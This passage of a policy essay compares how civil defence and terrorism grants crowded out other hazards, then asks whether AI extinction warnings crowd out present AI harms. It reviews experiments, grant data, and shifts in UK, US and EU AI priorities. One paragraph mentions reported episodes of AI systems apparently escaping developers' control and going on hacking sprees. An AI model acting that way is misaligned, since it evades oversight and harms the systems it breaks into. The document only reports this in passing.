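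Officials wanted to keep equipment from deteriorating, and they also told GAO that crews stay proficient with gear they use in everyday emergencies. They expected stronger general capabilities to improve the response to an attack. For a funder, this is the best argument for dual use. A fire crew that decontaminates people after motorway spills will probably do it better after a nerve gas attack than a crew that uses the equipment once a year.

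DHS promoted this flexibility in its grant rules for fiscal 2005. Most of its assistance still had to relate to tasks that a terrorist attack would require, but recipients could also use some of the approved equipment, training and exercises in other emergencies. A town could buy radios for use in an attack, for example, and also use them in a flood. States had to ask DHS when they were unsure. Many local requests also went through committees that covered several towns and services.

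Local officials had less freedom to shift terrorism grants to other hazards than their predecessors had with civil defence grants. Civil defence grants paid for staff time, which an office could move between hazards without permission, while about three-quarters of the planned spending under the main terrorism grants was for equipment from an approved list. The terrorism grants were also much larger, so Congress had more reason to watch them. Roberts argues that detailed federal instructions led to purchases of doubtful use, such as a $256,643 armoured truck with a rotating turret for the police in Fargo, North Dakota.

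Even so, local priorities diluted the terrorism agenda where the money supported general work. DHS helped fund fusion centres, state and local offices that combine information about threats. Roberts reports that most now analyse many kinds of crime, which annoyed federal officials who wanted them to concentrate on terrorism. The police chiefs who staffed these centres dealt with robberies and drug cases every week, much as the civil defence directors dealt with floods.

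Roberts prefers the civil defence model because it gave states discretion and attracted volunteers. But he accepts that it would not have protected the country from a nuclear attack, which is a serious failing if such protection was its purpose.

### What the 2006 reform changed

CNA (2026) dates a shift towards regional planning for large natural disasters to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. In October 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which, as Birkland notes, returned preparedness functions to FEMA. FEMA again handled both preparedness and response, and ran the main preparedness grants. The Act also barred DHS from diverting FEMA's staff and assets to its other agencies, except for assignments that did not reduce FEMA's ability to do its job.

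The Act left FEMA inside DHS, and the 2025 loan of staff for immigration work showed how much that could matter. It also left the largest grants tied to terrorism. A year later, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 reserved at least a quarter of the state and urban grant money for police work to prevent terrorism. States and cities could use the grants to prepare for other disasters if the same spending also built capabilities against terrorism. Congress had struck a similar bargain over civil defence in 1981.

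The mix of grants did change over the next two decades. The table compares GAO's figures for 2005 with the Congressional Research Service's for 2025. Prices rose by roughly 65% between those years.

| Grant | Fiscal 2005 | Fiscal 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General emergency management | $180 million | $320 million | +78% | about +8% |
| Cities at high risk of attack | $885 million | $554 million | −37% | about −62% |

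Funding for general emergency management rose relative to the urban grant mainly because the urban grant shrank. In real terms, the programme closest to the all-hazards doctrine grew by less than half a percent a year. The comparison covers only two programmes and two years, so it can't show when the change happened or whether the Act caused it.

### What the catastrophic threat lost

Nuclear preparedness lost the most in capabilities that floods and storms do not require, such as fallout shelters. According to Blanchard, President Kennedy's programme had identified 110 million shelter places and stocked 14 million of them with supplies by the time he died in 1963. In 1972 the civil defence agency decided that marking and stocking shelters did not fit dual use and postponed the work until a crisis. The old supplies ran out. A group of citizens had warned President Johnson in 1966 that such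 a plan was a "dangerous illusion", because a president might find it too provocative to begin in a fast-moving crisis.

FEMA later planned to evacuate cities before a nuclear attack. Congressional committees doubted that this would work, and FEMA redirected the 205 state planners it paid for towards evacuation plans for every hazard. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* complained that budget cuts had apparently ended planning for nuclear evacuation and had slashed or halted surveys of shelters. The foundation was campaigning for civil defence, but the cuts it lists are consistent with Blanchard's account. Hurricane evacuations give people practice in using roads and shelters, but not in keeping millions of people away from home for weeks while fallout decays.

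Frequent hazards caused only part of this loss, because the budget had already collapsed under Johnson, before dual use became policy. How much the loss mattered also depends on whether shelters would have worked. Blanchard says every government study found that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives in a nuclear war. Opponents thought civil defence was useless or feared it would make war more likely, and no nuclear war has tested either view.

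Responding to fires and floods gives agencies no practice in the five capabilities for preventing terrorist attacks, such as detecting weapons and analysing intelligence. Reserving part of the grants for prevention therefore makes sense even if terrorism received too much money overall.

### Why frequent hazards win relief more easily than preparation

Voters also limit how much money returns to frequent hazards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage.

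One reason for caution is that the government spent far less on preparedness than on relief, so any electoral reward for preparedness would be harder to detect. Relief also often reaches households directly, whereas people may not notice a stronger culvert that protects them. Voters might therefore reward preparedness if it were more visible.

If the finding is right, a president gets more credit for spending generously after a flood than for preparing for one. Local officials can still prepare to respond to floods by using terrorism money to buy radios and train rescue crews, but they can't use it for levees and flood buyouts, which depend on politicians who gain few votes by funding them.

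## Does talk of AI extinction risk crowd out concern about present harms?

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners concerned with the harms AI already causes have said that warnings about human extinction take attention, funding and lawmaking away from problems such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited workers. They also say that this suits the companies giving the warnings. Emergency managers made a similar complaint about terrorism crowding out floods, but they could cite grant tables, while the critics of extinction warnings have usually lacked a comparable record of money or time.

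Two public statements prompted the complaint. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The same day, Fortune (2023) objected that the statement drew attention away from demonstrable risks, such as propaganda and bias, towards possible long-term ones.

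### The critics' case

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023) had already published a reply to the March letter by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including ways to tell synthetic media from real media, but complained that it dealt with none of the existing harms, such as data theft, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models.

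In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender argued that AI companies publish alarming research that outsiders can't check, and that this research "misdirect[s] regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They pointed to the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender considered toothless. Meanwhile, they wrote, AI tools were already contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. Myers West and Kak, of the AI Now Institute, similarly complained in the Atlantic that debates about AI were far removed from how people use it.

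The most developed version of the crowding-out argument comes from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. They think this stops being true when people compare the two by expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability).

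Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.99%. On average, that would save 800,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, or more than 100 million lives if a trillion future people also count. Hardly any programme against wage theft or wrongful arrest could match either figure, so anyone who accepts this calculation will almost always put extinction first.

The example also shows a weakness in the objection, because the smaller figure is enormous even though it counts no future generations. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the 1% means anything. Loi and colleagues say that such numbers are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and that presenting them as probabilities hides ignorance. Legislatures rarely divide budgets by expected value, so the calculation may explain the priorities of some foundations better than those of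 governments.

Loi and colleagues do offer evidence about institutions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship scheme placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people with these concerns had access to a powerful office, but not that it led Heinrich to spend less time on present harms.

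### Does the fear suit the companies?

*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) traces AI companies' warnings to an old sales tactic. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer, accused IBM's sales staff of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt about his products. Kherroubi Garcia thinks AI companies now do this with their own products. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and when Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available in April 2026, each company presented itself as the only body competent to manage the danger. Regulators might then leave the job to the companies.

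Loi and colleagues add that a company loses little by worrying about extinction, because its profits continue if powerful AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, affects this year's sales.

But companies also have reasons to avoid such warnings. Anthropic gave up some revenue by restricting a model, and a public that believes AI could kill everyone may demand much stricter laws. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, consider such warnings a risky strategy for companies for that reason. They also note that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates by playing down the dangers of their products. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter that DAIR attacked, so he has a stake in the argument too.

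Evidence that a company benefits from talk of extinction would not show that such talk draws attention away from present harms. The company could gain prestige from its warnings while lawmakers, alarmed by the same warnings, spent more time on every kind of AI harm.

The criticism became prominent again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that AI was already causing harm and that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios had made matters worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) made the same case from the left. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

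Coxon is an awkward example of industry marketing, because he accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's own warnings are harder to interpret. In a leaked prospectus for its share sale, the company told investors that its work could pose existential risks to humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). That is a strange thing to tell potential investors, though lawyers also list remote dangers in such documents to protect companies from lawsuits.

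The Los Angeles Times columnist argued that such warnings obscure job losses and environmental damage from data centres. The columnist also discussed episodes in which AI systems seemed to escape their developers' control and go on hacking sprees, arguing that the systems were still under human control and that the people in charge had encouraged the behaviour and then failed to watch it closely. Break-ins that have already happened are present harms, but people who fear catastrophe also cite them as warnings.

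### The opposite worry

Some people who work on catastrophic risk fear that a broad alliance against AI's dangers would end up working mostly on present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development, has complained that "modern small issues" had "derailed" the effort to prevent extinction.

Some people have the opposite worry, that concern about present harms crowds out concern about extinction. They argue that halting AI development would also give societies time to deal with bias and unemployment, but that someone who considers bias the main problem may let development continue once a company has fixed it. Money and skilled people would then move to such fixes and away from research on controlling powerful systems. Others say that political fights over bias have made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the Trump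 administration that officials stop listening before anyone can explain the risk of catastrophe.

Civil defence lost staff time to floods in a similar way, because local planners dealt with floods every year but never with a nuclear war. Public opinion also pulls AI campaigners towards more immediate harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as losing their jobs. Campaigners on catastrophic risk therefore have good reason to form the alliance that Yudkowsky distrusts.

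Many of them nevertheless deny that the two concerns compete. They argue that explaining one danger of AI rarely makes another seem less serious, and that most remedies for one kind of harm don't hinder remedies for the other. A rule requiring companies to disclose how they train and test their models could help with both. Swoboda and colleagues give the counterexample of cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Disclosure is like an evacuation plan that works for both a flood and an attack, while data cleaning is more like raising houses on stilts, which helps only in a flood. The two agendas compete more if most of the money goes to measures that address only one kind of harm.

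### What reading about extinction does to people

The best test of the critics' claim concerns individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

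The researchers randomly divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

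Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. This question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

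The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
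|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
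| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Seven of the ten changes concern immediate harms, and six of those seven are increases, though only one is statistically reliable. If extinction stories reduced concern about present harms, most of these changes should have been decreases.

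The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, which only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But it recruited only Americans, so British readers could have caused the earlier fall. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very small distraction.

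All the groups, whatever they had read, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm includes threats to humanity's survival while immediate harm includes biased software. People may have rated how bad each harm seemed rather than how many would suffer, so the ratings are a poor guide to how they would divide a budget.

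The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose. Asking about immediate harms just after people had read about extinction may have restored some of the attention that the headlines had taken. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs greatly from seeing months of coverage. The surveys of the "finite pool of worry" during Covid-19 have a similar limitation, since people stayed worried about the climate but talked about it less.

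In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful statement of the finding than the article's title. The experiments could also test the opposite worry, that stories about immediate harms reduce concern about catastrophe, because one group read only stories about immediate harms. The article concentrates on the headlines about existential risk.

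Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had once made the distraction argument himself. When the experiments appeared in 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought talk of extinction risk had distracted neither individuals nor the advocacy groups that influence policy. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought had benefited both camps.

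### Attention and money in 2023

Critics are mostly worried about institutions, which the experiments did not observe. Swoboda and colleagues break that part of the claim into steps. They ask whether the effects critics describe, such as more investment in AI or more laws about future systems, are occurring, whether extinction talk causes them, and whether they would take anything away from work on present harms. They find most of these steps unsupported. For example, funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.

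They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that a governor can favor bills on present harms over bills on catastrophic risk. But we can't tell from it how many more bills on present harms lawmakers would have written if nobody had been talking about extinction.

For the wider pattern, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis whose author works in AI governance and acknowledges being closer to the catastrophic-risk camp. The analysis uses five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of prominent critics, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and a comparison with environmentalism.

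The analysis found that Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is evidence of crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects. The British organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That may be a sound division of labour, but it also resembles how FEMA kept its all-hazards duty while another office received the money.

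The search data are less reassuring than the analysis concluded. Using data from January 2022 onwards, it estimated how searches for other subjects changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. Searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell slightly, and both margins of error excluded zero, although the analysis listed only copyright as a possible loss. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose. This may be partly because reporters wanted critics to quote against the extinction statement, which would make the critics better known without helping their causes. The estimate also assumes that no unmeasured influence affected both kinds of search, and a single busy news week could violate that assumption.

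The follower counts are ambiguous in the same way. Critics gained followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage, but that coverage had given them something to argue against.

The grants are the most useful indicator because they can be compared in money. The table shows three pairs of grants as yearly amounts because the foundations paid them over different periods.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
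|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three organisations received more money in the year extinction risk became prominent or afterwards. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. These figures contradict any prediction that funders would abandon the field at once. But foundations take months to decide on grants, two funders are a small sample, and nearly everything connected with AI attracted more money after ChatGPT. Funding for work on present harms could have grown while its share of the total fell, as happened to natural hazards in the first-responder grants after 2001.

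Open Philanthropy's $336 million was probably additional money, as most of the biodefence money at the National Institutes of Health was. It displaced spending on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that work, which seems unlikely given its origins. The size of the sum may suggest displacement, since it is about fifty times the $6.8 million or so in Ford and MacArthur grants that the analysis lists for these three organisations since 2019. But the larger figure covers a whole research field, while the smaller one covers three small organisations.

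The comparison with environmentalism adds little. Environmentalists rarely accuse each other of distraction because few people care about local pollution while doubting climate change. In AI, many people who care about present harms think the larger danger is imaginary. The analysis suggested that the quarrel over distraction would disappear if people could agree on the size of the risks. If the chance of extinction is negligible, even an hour of a regulator's time on it is wasted, but if the chance is 1%, present harms may reasonably receive a smaller share of attention. Agreement on the risks would settle how much attention extinction deserves, but not whether present harms have lost any.

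### What would test the rest of the claim

The experiments contradict the claim that reading about extinction makes people care much less about present harms, at least in the short term. The grants and policies of 2023 are evidence against the more extreme idea that institutions would stop dealing with those harms, but they don't show whether extinction talk took some of the time and money those harms would otherwise have received. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle whether extinction talk diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

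Not all politicians give extinction risk the priority that critics say they do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. But a committee can say this and still spend most of its hearings on extinction, so its hearings also need to be counted by topic.

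Coverage of AI extinction risk surged in September 2026. A Los Angeles Times columnist's impression was that hardly a news website or cable show had ignored the story and that politicians were competing to propose laws. Researchers could test whether this attention crowded out concern about present AI harms by counting articles, hearings and bills on those harms before and after Coxon's warning. They would need a comparison, such as online harms unrelated to AI.

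Suppose a committee spent 20 hours a year on discrimination and fraud by AI before the extinction warning and 30 hours afterwards, while its time on other online harms rose from 20 hours to 40 because technology had become a popular subject. AI discrimination and fraud would have received ten hours fewer than expected if they had kept pace with the other harms, even though the increase alone would suggest that the warning helped. Researchers would have to check that nothing else, such as a social media scandal, explained the gap, and whether the missing hours went to hearings on catastrophe.

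Testing the claim about fellows in Congress requires a different comparison. Researchers could count the bills on present harms that each senator sponsored before and after taking a fellow from a catastrophic-risk programme, and compare the change with that among senators on the same committees who took none. Senators who accept such fellows may already be more interested in AI, so the change within each office matters more than the difference between offices.

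In philanthropy, the most informative cases are foundations that fund work on both present harms and catastrophic risk from a single budget. If their grants for discrimination or labour research shrank as their grants for catastrophic risk grew, while similar foundations that did not fund work on catastrophic risk kept their grants for such research steady, critics would have the evidence of crowding out that they now lack.

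## Which AI risks have gained and lost ground in government since 2023?

Governments have publicly set out their AI priorities in the remits of new agencies, draft regulations and the declarations of international summits. Much of this record dates from November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It shows which risks officials named and which they later stopped naming. It contains little about budgets or staff time, so a risk's removal from an agency's remit does not prove that its staff have stopped studying it.

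### Two institutes drop "safety"

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, at the Bletchley summit. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

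On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, would look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make sexual images of children.

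Bias clearly lost ground, but catastrophic risk was not the only risk to gain it. Governments were already worried about cyber-attacks and biotechnology at Bletchley, while the new team was assigned to fraud and abuse imagery, which are present harms. The dispute over extinction and present harms therefore explains this decision poorly, because the institute dropped one present harm and took on others that the police also deal with.

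Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". If they were right, the institute had done little on bias and gave up little by dropping it. Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with what ministers told Parliament in 2023, though a minister's list of subjects is poor evidence of what researchers actually did. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted people who took the change seriously, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

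Loss of control became less prominent but did not disappear. The press release does not include it among its examples, and neither does Kyle's (2025) letter explaining the new name to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee. But in a statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

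No disaster preceded the change, and its timing points to politics. Three days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle struck "a very similar note" when he promised to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using advanced models in defence created security risks of its own.

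On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, created under the Biden administration, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) listed the center's duties as testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and resisting other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list includes neither discrimination nor loss of control.

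Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, although the renamed centre would still evaluate safety. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is a fair reading for biological and cyber risks.

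"Demonstrable" probably means testable. Evaluators can ask a model for help with a pathogen and have experts score the answer, even if nobody has ever used a model to make a weapon. That would explain why loss of control was missing, since researchers disagreed about how to test for it. It doesn't explain the absence of discrimination, which is easier to measure than either, because a tester can submit the same job application under different names and compare the scores. The Trump administration associated work on bias with political interference in what AI systems may say, and Lutnick's complaint about "censorship" in the same statement suggests that this is why discrimination was left out. The new administration changed the American institute's priorities, and a political setting it helped create seems to have changed those of the British institute.

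### The European list of risks

The European Union's decisions are easier to follow because it published successive drafts. Its AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, separately from the products that other companies build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, sets out how companies can meet this duty.

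The European Commission's first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice set out an initial list of the risks that every relevant developer must consider. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contains the next version.

| Version | Risks that every developer must treat as systemic | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the list |
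| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated AI research; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider |

The final list includes more than catastrophes, since harmful manipulation covers campaigns that mislead voters. But discrimination was the only risk removed entirely, and all three risks most associated with catastrophe stayed.

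The drafters gave a legal reason. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Old and simple software can also reject people unfairly, so discrimination is arguably not specific to powerful models. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises a further argument, that a developer can't foresee every use of its model and that the companies building products on it should answer for human rights violations.

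The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputed this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that the same article names harm to fundamental rights as one way a risk can be systemic, and that the Act's preamble mentions bias and discrimination. It also argued that reach should count as well as capability, because a defect in one popular model spreads to thousands of applications. The drafters have a reasonable case on the wording alone, since a risk has to satisfy both parts of the definition. CDT's strongest reply is that discrimination satisfies both. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against people who spoke it, so at least one form of bias does grow with model size.

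The definition can't be the whole explanation. The experts worked under the same definition in December, when they kept discrimination on the list, and the second draft used specificity to advanced capabilities as one of its criteria. By March, they were applying it more strictly.

A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), suggests why. The groups were answering the argument that a narrower list would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by following frameworks that many companies already used, and they replied that those frameworks were not adequate for complying with the Act. The list did overlap with industry practice. METR, a research group that tests AI models, wrote an example of a company framework based mainly on the third draft. The example listed the same four risks and described its purpose as dealing with "potential catastrophic risks". Companies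 had been writing such policies since 2023, so drafters in Brussels could copy existing tests and documents for catastrophic risks, much as Congress could enlarge an existing terrorism grant programme in 2001.

Human rights groups regained a little ground in the final text. The European Commission's version directs developers looking for further risks to draw on a long list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes these examples from the four risks that developers must always assess.

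Suppose a company finds that its model ranks job applicants lower when they have foreign names. The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required the company to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text requires it to consider discrimination when listing possible risks, then ask whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. If the company decides that older models have the same fault, it can leave discrimination out, but it can't exclude biological weapons on those grounds, even if its model knows little biology.

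The code also gives companies more time to report harm to rights. After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, a company has two days to report a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines probably reflect how fast each kind of damage can spread. They don't rank harms by severity, since a company has ten days to report a death.

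### Postponed rules and a new ban

The drafters also justified the shorter list by saying the removed risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT listed the gaps in that protection. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's rules on fundamental rights apply to finished products, not the underlying model, and only some of the organisations that use high-risk products must assess the effect on people's rights.

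In July 2026 the EU postponed the most important of those other parts, the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

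The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. A company can now be fined over its assessment of weapons risk, while a firm that sells hiring software has another 16 months before the high-risk rules apply. Existing laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data still cover that firm. But the code left discrimination to a part of the Act that is not yet in force, so the justification for leaving it out of the code is considerably weaker than it was in March 2025.

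The delay is a real loss for people whom hiring software treats unfairly, but attention to catastrophic risk probably didn't cause it. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and because it wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on European business. The 2024 law had already set the date when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would begin. If the EU had never regulated those models, the standards for hiring software would still have been late.

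One present harm also gained ground in the Omnibus, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The experts had left abuse imagery as an open question in the code's first draft and put it among the additional risks in the second. Then, around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs and published the results, which caused outrage across Europe. Legislators added the ban even though the same law gave companies more time to comply with rules on discrimination.

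Biased hiring software and fake nude images differ in how easily people can see the harm. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her application, let alone how it scored everyone else's, whereas a woman who finds a fake naked photograph of herself online knows exactly what has happened, and so does anyone she tells. A ban on one kind of tool is also much simpler to write than a standard for fair hiring software, so visibility may not be the only reason governments have treated the two harms differently.

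### From safety to investment

The summits after Bletchley moved away from catastrophic risk, but mostly towards economic opportunity rather than present harms. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" but devoted their joint agenda to the risks of the most advanced models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government's summary of the talks described misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that dealing with future risks did not rule out dealing with existing ones.

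France and India chaired the next full summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. It produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), whose priorities included the future of work, environmental sustainability and cooperation on international rules, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Transformer's *Leaked* reports that a draft circulated beforehand "barely mentions AI risks" and that experts called it a wasted opportunity.

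Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories, and named the United States and the United Kingdom as the two prominent absentees. Britain objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did not address national security enough. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit closed, and bias disappeared from its remit. Britain's objection was thus consistent with its own change of priorities toward security.

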